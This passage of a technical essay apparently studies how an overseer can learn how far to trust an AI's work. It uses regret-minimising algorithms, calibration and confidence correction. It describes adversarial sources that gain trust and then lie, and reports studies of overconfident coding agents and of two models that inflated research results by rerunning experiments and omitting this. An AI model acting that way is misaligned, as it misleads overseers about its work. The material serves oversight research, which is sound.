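Here $\theta$ is a hypothesis and $\omega$ is the learning rate. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), $\omega$ sets how much the data influence the final belief, and ordinary Bayes is the case where the loss is log loss and $\omega = 1$. The formula is the same as Hedge's, except that it allows unequal starting weights. Generalised Bayesian inference is meant to produce a sound belief about some quantity, whereas Hedge was designed to limit regret.

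The choice of loss can reverse the decision in the example. The next table shows how reliable the AI must be for an overseer that considers only the 50% and 99% hypotheses to settle on the 99% one, and so accept in the long run.

| Loss used to score the two hypotheses | Overseer ends up accepting if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|
| Log loss (Bayes' rule) | 85.1% of the time |
| Squared difference between forecast and outcome | 74.5% |
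| Loss of the decision that fits the hypothesis | 70% |
| Absolute difference between forecast and outcome | 50% |

Only the third row has the correct threshold. In that row, the 99% hypothesis is assigned the loss from accepting and the 50% hypothesis is assigned the loss from working by hand, so the overseer's procedure is the same as the original version of Hedge.

One can also change the learning rate, which is the power to which the likelihood is raised in the update. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen showed why this might help. They fitted standard regression models, which assume equally noisy data throughout, to data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, updating by Bayes' rule shifted belief towards ever more complicated models. Their remedy, SafeBayes, learns the rate from the data. It tends to pick small rates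 when the ordinary Bayesian belief isn't concentrating as it should, and they report encouraging results on their data.

A smaller fixed learning rate would only delay the overseer's mistake. An overseer that puts 61% belief in the 99% hypothesis and 39% in the 50% hypothesis estimates reliability at 80%, and slow updating keeps it near that mix for longer. But the log-odds of the 99% hypothesis still fall on average. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate drops below 70% after about 160 tasks on a typical record.

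There is also no agreed way to choose the rate. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) notes that $\omega = 1$ is the standard choice when the model is correct, and that other values can give better-calibrated beliefs when it is wrong. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) surveys several selection methods and cites a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin in which no tested method handled severe misspecification in every case. Hedge's rate is easier to set because it only has to minimise the regret bound, and for that the overseer needs only the number of options and the number of tasks. The resulting weights need not be good estimates of anything.

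### When the model is right

Bayes' rule does better if one of the two hypotheses is true. The table gives average total losses over 1,000 tasks, again with Hedge's learning rate set to 0.075.

| AI right | Better fixed choice | Bayesian overseer | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 300 | 300 | 310 |
| 80% | 200 | 297 | 210 |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 19 |

In the first and last rows, the Bayesian overseer loses less than half a unit more than the better choice. It learns quickly because it starts with specific hypotheses about how often the AI is right. A wrong result is 50 times as likely under the 50% hypothesis as under the 99% one, so a single early wrong result is usually enough to make the overseer do the work by hand. Hedge treats the same result as weak evidence and loses about 9 units more than the better choice while it learns.

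Those 9 units are the extra loss an overseer accepts for protection against a wrong model. In the middle row, that protection reduces the loss by 87 units. If these three cases were the only ones, it would be worthwhile for any overseer that gave the 80% case a probability above about 10%. A learning rate that decreases over time would reduce the extra loss.

The overseer can also use the Bayesian's advice without depending on it, by running Hedge over three options: accepting, working by hand, and doing whatever the Bayesian overseer would do. Its regret against the best of the three is at most 23.4 over 1,000 tasks, compared with 18.6 for two options. The overseer does nearly as well as the Bayesian in the long run if the Bayesian's model is right, and Hedge shifts weight to the other options if the model is wrong.

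### The case for trusting a source by its record

Once following a source's advice counts as an option, the same method can weigh any collection of sources. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used it to answer the much older question of why anyone should trust a source because it was right before. David Hume objected that past success supports future success only if the future resembles the past, and that our only evidence that it will is that it has done so before.

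In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach tried to avoid the circularity of using induction to justify induction. He argued that induction will succeed if any method does, so we lose nothing by using it. As Sterkenburg explains, the argument fails because a clairvoyant could perfectly predict a sequence with no stable frequencies for Reichenbach's rule to find. Schurz repairs the argument by applying induction to the methods instead of the events, which he calls *meta-induction*. A learner that weights methods by their success will come to follow the clairvoyant if the clairvoyant keeps being right.

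Put in terms of sources, and following Sterkenburg's reconstruction, the argument runs:

1. The learner has a finite pool of sources, sees their predictions before making its own, and can score them all afterwards.
2. Some ways of weighting sources by past success do nearly as well as the best source in the pool, whatever sequence of events occurs.
3. A learner is justified in following a rule that does nearly as well as the best available source whatever happens.
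4. One source has so far been much more successful than the rest.
5. The rule now gives that source nearly all the weight, so the learner is justified in relying on it now.

The second premise is a theorem, and its proof does not assume that the future resembles the past. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz state it in *Meta-inductive Probability Aggregation and Optimal Scoring* for a rule slightly different from Hedge. The learner predicts a weighted average of what the sources predict. Each source's weight is proportional to the amount by which its average success exceeds the learner's, and sources that have done worse than the learner get no weight. If there are $n$ sources and the loss is convex (meaning that the loss of the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses), the learner's average success after $t$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{n/t}$ below that of the best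 source. For two sources and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 0.045 per round. With Hedge's exponential weights, the bound is 0.019.

The third premise sets a weaker standard for justification than one might expect. *Epistemic Engineering* (Feldbacher-Escamilla, 2019) explicitly treats justification as relative, so a method can be justified if it does best among the available methods, even if it doesn't do well in absolute terms. This seems reasonable to me as a standard for action, since the learner has to rely on something.

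### Sources that err when imitated

The theorem must hold even against *deceivers*, sources that predict well until someone follows them. Deceivers defeat follow-the-leader, the strategy of imitating whichever source has the best record.

Suppose two sources each predict whether a piece of work is right. On every task, the source to which the learner gives more weight is wrong and the other is right. If the weights are equal, the first source is wrong and the second is right. The imitator breaks ties in favour of the first source, so it starts by copying that source and makes an error. The second source now has the better record, so the imitator switches to it and makes another error. The records are then level and the cycle repeats. After 1,000 tasks, each source has made 500 errors and the imitator has made 1,000.

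Hedge divides its weight almost equally between the two. With a learning rate of 0.075, the source that errs has a weight of 0.5 on one task and 0.519 on the next, so the total loss is about 509. A deceiver can hurt this learner only in proportion to the deceiver's weight, and it loses some of that weight each time it does so. Sterkenburg makes the general point that any sequence of events that gives the weighted learner a high loss rate must also give every source in the pool a high loss rate.

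A loss of 509 in 1,000 tasks is still slightly worse than flipping a coin, and the learner can do much better only if the pool also contains a more reliable source.

### How far the argument reaches

Sterkenburg accepts much of Schurz's argument but qualifies it in several ways. One is that the fourth premise must assume a great deal of past success, more than just having the best record. Suppose a learner runs Hedge over 100 sources, with the learning rate set for 1,000 tasks, and the best source has lost 20 units less than each of the others. That source has only 32% of the weight, so the other 99 outweigh it if they agree with one another. It would need an advantage of about 39 units to reach 95%.

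Even then, the learner is justified only in relying on the source for now. A source with an excellent record may later stop outperforming the others, and the weighting rule would then drop it. This limitation matters to philosophers who want to justify induction as a permanent policy. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, also questions the step from justified meta-induction to justified induction about events. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* grants the first half of the argument but raises further problems for this second half. The limitation matters less to an overseer, which only has to decide about the next task.

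A more practical problem is that doing nearly as well as the best source in a pool is of little use if the pool leaves out the sources that matter, and new sources keep appearing. In a follow-up paper, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that applies to an expanding pool. Schurz replied in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) by extending the theorem to pools that grow without limit, provided the number of methods grows less than exponentially over time.

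Hedge's bound suggests why the limit lies there. The guarantee per task is $\sqrt{\ln K/2T}$, which goes to zero only if the logarithm of the number of sources grows more slowly than the number of tasks. With 1,000 sources after 1,000 tasks it is 0.06. If the number of sources doubled with every task, it would stay at 0.59 for ever. (This bound assumes that every source was there from the start, so it is only a guide to the harder case.)

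Schurz's reply covers the number of sources an overseer is likely to meet, since the number of models AI developers release doesn't grow exponentially with the number of tasks. But it doesn't give the overseer a track record for a new model. The overseer must either give that model its own starting weight or treat it as a continuation of the previous version, and the theorem doesn't settle which is wiser.

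### A novice among experts

Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice*, applies these methods to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's problem of how a novice should decide between two experts who disagree, when the novice lacks the expertise to judge their arguments. Herrmann answers that the novice can weight both experts by their records and use the average, without choosing between them or understanding how either reached a conclusion.

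This works only if the novice can tell afterwards who was right. A novice watching two mathematicians solve a problem can't learn which one to trust if neither answer can be checked. If a reliable computer checked the answers, the novice could learn this without being able to solve the problem. Similarly, an overseer doesn't need to be able to produce or follow an AI's work, but it does need to find out the outcome.

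Herrmann also asks why the novice shouldn't be Bayesian. He accepts that the ideal would be to treat the experts' statements as evidence and update on them, but in practice nobody can write down a probability for every combination of statements and events. Weighting the experts by past success needs only a prediction of the next observable event and a loss for each expert.

He recommends using the weights to form probabilities and then making the decision separately, whereas Hedge in the running example learns the decision directly. He gives good reasons for a government to do this: the public may not accept a decision made by lot, people with different values can share a forecast, and forecasts are often quicker to score than policies. He also thinks the exact loss function matters little in many policy settings, and suggests an easy, well-studied one such as absolute loss or log loss. This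 can go wrong, as in the example with the two hypotheses, where the AI is right 80% of the time and absolute loss leads the overseer to accept, but log loss leads it to work by hand. If the pool contains no accurate forecaster, the overseer has to choose the loss with its decision in mind.

Herrmann considers experts who want the novice to fail. He cites Truong and colleagues, who found that such an expert's best strategy under log loss is to lie every time. Under absolute loss, in a restricted setting, it is to be honest until it has enough weight and then lie. Both results assume that the expert knows in advance the true outcome and what every other expert will predict, which Herrmann finds implausible in politics. The first assumption is less far-fetched for an AI reporting on its own work, because an AI that deliberately introduced an error would know about it before the overseer did.

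## Using the confidence an AI states about its own work

So far the overseer has trusted all of the AI's work equally. That wastes information if the AI is reliable on some tasks and not on others. In the earlier example, where the AI got 50 data-entry tasks right and 50 contract summaries wrong, accepting only the data entry would have cut the overseer's loss from 30 to 15.

An AI's report can also state its confidence, the probability it gives that its work is right. If the AI states 95% for the data entry and 60% for the summaries, the overseer can tell the two apart without knowing anything about either or believing the numbers.

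### A separate learner for each level

The most cautious method treats stated confidence as a label. The overseer runs one copy of Hedge on reports with a stated confidence of 95% and another on reports with a stated confidence of 60%. Each copy learns only from its own reports and keeps its own lead and trust.

With a learning rate of 0.33, the best for 50 tasks, the two copies lose about 19 in total. A single copy has an expected loss of at least about 30 if the two kinds of task arrive in random order. The result would be the same if the AI stated 60% on the data entry and 95% on the summaries, because each copy learns from outcomes how reliable the work is at its stated confidence.

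The drawback is that each copy has less to learn from. Suppose the AI uses ten levels and states each of them on 100 of 1,000 tasks. Hedge's regret bound for two options and 100 tasks is 5.9, so the total is

$$10\sqrt{\frac{100\ln 2}{2}} \approx 59,$$

compared with 18.6 for one learner on all 1,000 tasks. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, prove the general version. If a learner's regret after $T$ tasks is at most $\alpha(T)$, and $\alpha$ grows ever more slowly, then one copy for each of $m$ levels has a total regret of at most $m\,\alpha(T/m)$. For Hedge, this multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{m}$.

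The bound is highest when the AI states every level equally often. If it states one level on 900 tasks and spreads the other nine over the remaining 100, the bound is 35. But these figures assume that the overseer knows in advance how often each level will come up. If it doesn't, and instead gradually lowers each copy's learning rate, the bound for ten equally common levels is 83.

The larger bound uses a harder benchmark, the best choice at each level. By these guarantees, ten levels are worth using if the best choice at each level would save more than about 40 over the 1,000 tasks compared with the better fixed choice.

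### Confidence-rated experts

An overseer can let stated confidence set how much each result counts, instead of splitting its record. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour developed this idea in *From External to Internal Regret*, where each option has a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far it applies to the current task. The learner ignores any option at 0, which is called "asleep".

In the running example, a stated confidence of 70% or less gives no reason to accept, so the "accept" option can sleep on those reports. Above 70%, its rating rises linearly from 0 to 1 at full confidence. A stated confidence of 73% therefore gives a rating of 0.1, and 97% gives 0.9. Working by hand always has a rating of 1.

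Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, show how to turn any ordinary learner into one that uses such ratings. With Hedge, the steps are:

1. Multiply each option's weight by its rating, and choose options in proportion to the results.
2. When the outcome appears, compare each option's loss with the overseer's own expected loss.
3. Multiply each option's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{rating} \times \text{gap}}$, where the gap is the option's loss minus the overseer's.

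If "accept" has 20 times the weight of "by hand", the overseer has a 0.95 probability of accepting a report that states 97% confidence and a 0.67 probability of accepting one that states 73%. For a given gap, an error at 97% confidence lowers the logarithm of the weight on accepting by nine times as much as an error at 73%.

This learner has low *confidence regret*. For accepting, that is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t\,\big(\ell_t - (1-y_t)\big),$$

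where $I_t$ is the rating, $\ell_t$ the overseer's expected loss and $1-y_t$ the loss from accepting. Gaillard and colleagues prove that it equals ordinary regret on a suitably modified set of losses. Hedge's usual bound therefore carries over, and over 1,000 tasks it is still 18.6, however many levels the AI uses.

The lower figure has a weaker guarantee. Suppose the AI alternates between reports stating 95% confidence, which are always right, and reports stating 75%, which are always wrong. With a low learning rate, an overseer using one shared learner settles at a trust of 0.67 for the first kind and 0.29 for the second, and loses 0.3 per task, no better than working by hand. Using a separate learner for each confidence level would bring the loss towards 0.15 per task. The shared learner doesn't revise the AI's confidence scale, so it can't learn that reports stating 75% are always wrong.

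The bound also means little for an AI that is always hesitant. If every report states 73%, confidence regret can't exceed 30 over 1,000 tasks, so a guarantee of 18.6 barely constrains the overseer. Ideally the guarantee would shrink in proportion to the ratings. Gaillard and colleagues point out that Blum and Mansour's shrinks only with their square root, so ratings a tenth as large reduce it to about a third. Gaillard and colleagues' algorithm gives each option its own learning rate, and its guarantee shrinks proportionally, apart from a small additional term. *AdaNormalHedge*, from *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015), also handles ratings. It needs no learning rate and works with options that the overseer didn't know about at the start.

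Ratings have another use that may matter more in practice. A single report can state 90% confidence, concern a contract and come from a new version of the AI, so an overseer using separate learners would need one for every combination of conditions. Blum and Mansour pair each option with each condition and treat every pair as an expert that is awake when the condition holds. The overseer then has low regret on contracts, on the new version's work and on reports stating 90%, all at once. The regret bound for each condition grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs.

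### Calibration

The overseer would have much less to learn if it could take the stated numbers literally. Let $n(c)$ be the number of reports that state confidence $c$, and let $r(c)$ be the fraction of them that turn out right. The AI is *calibrated* if $r(c) = c$ at every level it uses. Real records are never exact, so Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use a score that averages the squared errors:

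$$\mathcal{K}_T = \sum_c \frac{n(c)}{T}\,\big(r(c)-c\big)^2.$$

An AI is calibrated in the long run if this score goes to zero.

If the reports are calibrated, the AI's work at each confidence level is right as often as stated. The overseer can then accept whenever the AI states 70% or more. This rule makes the best choice at every level, so its regret against any fixed choice is zero or less. An overseer that loses only 0.1 by working by hand can use the same reports with a threshold of 90%. The AI can state its confidence without being told who will read the report or how much they would lose from a mistake.

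This is consistent with the earlier result that no deterministic rule is no-regret. An AI that errs whenever its work is about to be accepted would be wrong on every report stating 70% or more, so it wouldn't be calibrated.

Imperfect calibration causes regret only if it puts a report on the wrong side of the threshold. If reports stating 80% are right 65% of the time, accepting them loses 0.35 instead of 0.3, a regret of 0.05 per task. If reports stating 95% are right 80% of the time, the overseer should accept them anyway and has no regret. The overseer with the 90% threshold would have a regret of 0.1 on each of these reports. In general, the regret at any level is at most the gap between stated confidence and actual reliability.

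Calibration is a form of no regret. Suppose we score the AI's stated probabilities by their squared distance from the outcome (1 for right and 0 for wrong). Swap regret is how much the AI could have improved its score by consistently replacing each level of confidence with another, such as every 90% with 75% and every 60% with 40%. The best such change replaces each level with the fraction of the time the AI was right at that level, and it improves the average score by exactly $\mathcal{K}_T$. Chen and colleagues state this for every *proper scoring rule*, a loss on stated probabilities whose expected value is lowest when the AI states its probability honestly.

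But calibrated reports can still be uninformative. The table compares five AIs that are each right 75% of the time. The last column shows what the overseer would lose if it knew how often the AI was right at each stated confidence level.

| What the AI states | Calibrated? | Loss per task, accepting at 70% and above | Loss per task, knowing what each level means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every task | yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
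| 80% on half, 70% on half | yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% on half, 60% on half | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100% on right work, 0% on wrong work | yes | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 60% on right work, 50% on wrong work | no | 0.30 | 0.075 |

The first AI's reports contain no information about individual tasks. The second AI's reports separate easier tasks from harder ones, but neither level falls below the threshold, so the information never changes a decision. The last AI is badly calibrated, but its reports separate right work from wrong perfectly, so an overseer that learned to read them would do as well as with the fourth AI.

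Foster and Hart recommend judging forecasters by the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. It is the sum of the calibration score and a *refinement score*, which measures how mixed the outcomes are at each confidence level. The first AI in the table has a refinement score of 0.19 and the last has 0. Calibration is poor evidence of knowledge. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised forecaster can guarantee calibration on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about the subject.

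### Learning a correction curve

The last row of the table suggests a third method, which is to learn how reliable each stated level is. Foster and Hart do this by simply replacing each level the AI states with the fraction of its previous reports at that level that were right. If the AI has stated 90% on 100 tasks and was right on 60 of them, they replace its next 90% with 60%.

On any sequence of tasks, the corrected forecasts have a Brier score no higher than the refinement score of the AI's original forecasts, plus an error that goes to zero as the number of tasks grows. Summed over all tasks, this error grows only with the logarithm of their number, and Chen and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate. The overseer can therefore correct the AI's calibration in the long run without losing the information in its forecasts.

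If the AI might adapt, the overseer needs Hedge or another randomised rule to turn the curve into decisions. Accepting work whenever the corrected figure is above 70% amounts to running follow-the-leader separately at each level of stated confidence, and it can fail just as badly, even though the corrected forecasts score well.

The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated either, so Foster and Hart give a second, randomised procedure whose forecasts are both corrected and calibrated. For right-or-wrong outcomes, Chen and colleagues found the first procedure that guarantees calibration while correcting at the best possible rate.

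Practitioners often fit a smooth curve with two parameters, a method called *Platt scaling*. Where a confidence level has few reports, the curve also draws on reports at nearby levels, but it may go out of date. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, tested such curves on systems that estimate the probabilities of future events. One system chose between several forecasting methods for each question and had a Brier score of 0.1846 on questions from October 2025. A curve fitted to questions from 2024 worsened the score to 0.1882, and separate curves for each source of questions worsened it to 0.2004.

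Wang tested refitting on a related problem, using thresholds to choose between methods. Refitting the thresholds as earlier questions resolved, instead of freezing them, reduced the average Brier score from 0.1867 to 0.1839 over 16 later sets of questions. The gain is small, and a simple forecast from historical data scored 0.1841, but the comparison favours updating a correction continually over fitting it once.

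### When higher confidence means higher reliability

The overseer doesn't need a separate learner for each of the ten confidence levels if reports stating higher confidence are always at least as reliable as those stating lower confidence. It only needs to find the lowest level to accept. Ten levels give eleven possible thresholds, counting "accept everything" and "accept nothing", and Hedge can treat each as an option. Its regret bound over 1,000 tasks is 34.6, compared with 59 for separate learners. With 100 levels, the bounds are 48 and 186.

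Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study this saving when the person also has a view of each case. Before seeing the AI's confidence, the person forms their own, at one of a few levels. Without further assumptions, they prove that the regret of any learner must in the worst case grow at least like

$$\sqrt{(\text{human levels}) \times (\text{AI levels}) \times T}.$$

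The regret bound does not depend on the number of AI confidence levels under *perfect alignment*, which means that the event in question never becomes less likely when the AI's confidence, the person's confidence, or both rise. The best policy then sets a threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of human confidence. Every past outcome helps to estimate all the thresholds, so regret grows at most like $\sqrt{(\text{human levels}) \times T\log T}$. If the number of human levels is small enough compared with $T$, the bound does not depend on that number either.

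Calibration doesn't guarantee alignment. Suppose the AI states 90% confidence on 80 data-entry tasks, all of which it gets right, and on 20 contract summaries, half of which it gets right. It states 80% on another 20 data-entry tasks, all of which it gets right, and on 80 summaries, three-quarters of which it gets right. Both levels are perfectly calibrated. Yet an overseer that can recognise a contract should accept the summaries at 80% and redo those at 90%, even though the AI was more confident in the ones at 90%.

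Corvelo Benz and colleagues also ran their algorithm on data from two experiments in which people made simple decisions with AI help. When a weaker form of alignment held, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could have lower regret than one that didn't, even though the data violated that assumption. Their guarantee assumes that cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and their algorithm always picks the threshold with the best record. Running Hedge over the thresholds therefore seems safer against an adaptive AI.

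### Learning where an evaluator is reliable

An overseer deciding whether to trust a report can use features of the task as well as the AI's stated confidence. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, consider a learner that relies on several evaluators, human or AI. An evaluator may judge mathematics honestly but tell people what they want to hear about politics, so a single trust score for each evaluator would be misleading. They prove that following the average or median evaluator leads to regret proportional to $T$ if biased evaluators dominate some part of the task space.

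Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. Predict from the features of the task how likely each evaluator is to be truthful on it.
2. Choose the action that looks best given past feedback, with some allowance for uncertainty.
3. On a small random fraction of tasks, find out the truth and update the predictions about each evaluator.
4. Learn from the evaluators' feedback, weighted by their predicted truthfulness.

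Regret then grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ if the boundary between an evaluator's honest and dishonest tasks is simple enough to learn. Ghasemi and Crowley report that the method recovered the truth even when 80% of the evaluators were adversarial.

They also find that trusting a biased evaluator introduces an error that more data won't remove, while ignoring an honest one only slows learning if there are other honest evaluators to learn from. An overseer who has only one AI and wrongly distrusts it loses 0.3 on every task the overseer does by hand, for as long as the mistake lasts.

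### How well AI systems predict their own success

These methods can only use the information that the stated confidence contains. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how informative stated confidence is for coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that typically require changes to several files. For each of three models, one agent attempted the task and a second agent using the same model estimated the probability of success. The second agent could read the code but couldn't run it.

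| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after the attempt | Discrimination before the attempt | Discrimination after the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. All three models were heavily overconfident. Their estimates were also a poor guide to which attempts had failed, which is the more serious problem for an overseer because no correction curve can fix it.

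The estimates made before the attempt were slightly better at separating successes from failures for all three models, although 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewing agent. In one case the estimate before the attempt was 45%, with a correct description of the main risk. It rose to 82% after the agent saw the finished code, which was wrong.

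Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. The average gap between stated and actual success rates fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at a little over twice the cost per review. But for GPT, the instruction lowered estimates about equally on successes and failures. Platt scaling reduced the gap to 0.01 without this instruction, but stating 35% on every task would do the same. After such a correction, the overseer in the running example would do nearly all of these tasks by hand, so it would avoid the losses from false confidence but gain little from the AI.

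Polling several models wouldn't have helped much. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Kaddour and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues, which found that language models were systematically overconfident when predicting their success on coding tasks.

Newer measurements show the same bias to varying degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks in a computer terminal from the task descriptions alone. On one benchmark, the average prediction exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 22 and 38 points for the much smaller Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their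 success rates fell. A correction learned on easier tasks would therefore be slightly too small for harder ones.

Training can make the stated numbers more useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched the outcome of its task. In two text-based simulated environments, the agent's confidence became a usable early warning of failure, and in the main one this happened without lowering its success rate. Most of the improvement came from the agent learning which tasks it tends to fail. It did not learn which attempts at a given task would fail. Its confidence would therefore help an overseer decide which tasks to do by hand, but not which of several attempts at a task to accept. Results in a third environment, a simulated shop, were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded there.

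Much of what an AI reports about its work has no number attached. The research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model, then compared their results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, while Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

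Both models reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their working notes show that they knew this would exaggerate the gain. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also oversold the novelty of their methods. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate. The evidence covers only two models on one task, so an overseer can't get a usable error rate from it.

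Whether an overseer records a report as right depends on what it counts as the outcome. Owen and Bye describe the claims of novelty as not directly untrue, but say they left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. An overseer that checked each sentence for accuracy might have recorded those claims as right. One that reran the experiments and checked whether the new method beat the baseline would have recorded Fable 5's report as wrong.

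## Whether trust settles at the right level

Under full feedback, whether trust settles at the right level depends on whether the AI has fixed reliability, changes between versions, or learns from what the overseer accepts.

### An AI of fixed reliability

If the AI is right a fraction $q$ of the time, the lead changes on average by

$$0.3q - 0.7(1-q) = q - 0.7$$

per task. At 90% reliability it grows by 0.2 per task, so trust under Hedge approaches 1. At 65% it falls by 0.05 per task, and trust approaches 0. Trust doesn't settle at 0.9 or 0.65, nor should it, since matching trust to reliability only raises the loss.

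Trust moves slowly when the AI's accuracy is close to the break-even point. With a learning rate of 0.075, trust takes about 200 tasks on average to reach 0.95 if the AI is right 90% of the time, and about 2,000 if it is right 72% of the time.

Each mistake near the break-even point adds little loss. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that when the learning rate decreases over time, the total extra loss is of order $1/\text{gap}$, where the gap is the difference between the two options' average losses per task. Their proof splits the record into two phases. In the first, which lasts roughly $1/\text{gap}^2$ tasks, chance can obscure which option is better. Each wrong choice in this phase loses only the gap on average, so the phase adds about $1/\text{gap}$ to the loss. In the second, the better option is usually well ahead, and the weight on the other shrinks so fast that it adds little more loss.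 In the running example, the extra loss adds up to about 3 for the 90% AI and 35 for the 72% AI, however long the overseer continues.

At exactly 70% there is no gap, because every level of trust loses 0.3 per task on average. The lead drifts at random, and trust need not settle. With a fixed learning rate, trust eventually drifts close to 0 and close to 1, over and over. With the decreasing rate, trust keeps changing, but after many tasks it has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 0.32 and 0.68 at any given moment. Two overseers who see different samples of the same AI's work could therefore disagree about it indefinitely without either making a mistake.

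### An AI that changes

Suppose the AI is right half the time for 200 tasks, and then the developer replaces it with a version that is right 95% of the time. The lead is about −40 at the changeover. The new version raises it by 0.25 per task, so trust takes about 160 tasks to get back to 0.5. The learning rate doesn't affect this delay, because trust passes 0.5 when the lead passes zero.

The overseer loses about 40 more than if it had started accepting immediately. But ordinary regret barely reflects the delay, because after 360 tasks, always accepting and always working by hand have both lost 108 on average, and the overseer has lost roughly the same. Ortner cites a similar warning from Sébastien Bubeck and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi that regret can become practically meaningless in a changing environment if every fixed choice does badly.

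The delay is just as long when the AI gets worse. After 200 tasks at 90% reliability, the lead is 40. If the next version is right only half the time, trust stays above 0.5 for another 200 tasks, and the overseer again loses about 40. In both cases, the delay grows with the length of the record under the old version.

Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, trace a similar delay in two-player games to FTRL's use of the whole record. They contrast it with gradient descent, which stores only the current strategy. For the overseer, gradient descent means raising trust by a fixed step after each right result and lowering it by a larger one after each wrong result, while keeping it between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.25, the steps are 0.0375 up and 0.0875 down. This matches the quadratic rule until trust reaches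 0 or 1. At those limits, the quadratic rule keeps adding to the lead, whereas gradient descent discards any movement past the limit. Starting from zero, trust in the new version therefore reaches 0.5 after about 16 tasks instead of 160.

Programs for solving large sequential games show the same contrast. Cai and colleagues point out that regret matching performs much worse in practice than a variant called regret matching plus, even though their regret guarantees are similar. Later work found that regret matching corresponds to FTRL and regret matching plus to gradient descent.

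### Fixed Share

An overseer can keep Hedge's update and still adapt quickly if neither option's weight is allowed to become tiny. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, developed this approach for situations where different advisers are best at different times. Their algorithm, *Fixed Share*, adds one step to Hedge. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write it in a form that for two options becomes:

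1. Update trust as in Hedge, which gives a provisional value $v$.
2. Set trust for the next task to $(1-\alpha)\,v + \alpha/2$.

The second step redistributes a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight evenly. With $\alpha = 0.02$, trust cannot fall below 0.01 or rise above 0.99. A simpler version runs Hedge unchanged between those limits and holds trust at a limit whenever Hedge would push it past.

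With this hard floor and a learning rate of 0.5, the new version raises the log-odds of accepting by 0.125 per task. Trust has to rise from odds of 1 to 99 to even odds, which takes

$$\frac{\ln 99}{0.125} \approx 37 \text{ tasks}.$$

The floor adds loss even if nothing changes, because the overseer keeps accepting some work from a bad AI and redoing some work from a good one. The table compares the methods for the change from 50% to 95% reliability. The last column gives the extra loss per task under the old version, compared with always working by hand.

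| Method | Typical trust in the old version | Tasks until trust reaches 0.5 | Extra loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | almost 0 | 160 | almost 0 |
| Hedge with a 1% floor | 0.01 | 37 | 0.003 |
| Fixed Share, $\alpha = 0.02$ | 0.12 | 14 | 0.02 |
| Fixed Share, $\alpha = 0.002$ | 0.015 | 30 | 0.003 |
| Gradient descent | 0.05 | 14 | 0.01 |

Fixed Share with $\alpha = 0.02$ keeps trust well above its minimum of 0.01, because it adds a little trust after every task. With $\alpha = 0.002$, it behaves much like the hard floor. This fits Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' finding that the two approaches have essentially equivalent guarantees.

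The hard floor looks worthwhile here. It reduces the loss from a late switch from about 40 to about 9, and adds about 3 to the loss per 1,000 tasks. But it only helps if the learning rate is high enough. At a rate of 0.075, trust is still 0.047 after the 200 bad tasks, so it never reaches the floor, and recovery takes 160 tasks as before. An overseer that expects changes needs a higher learning rate as well as a floor.

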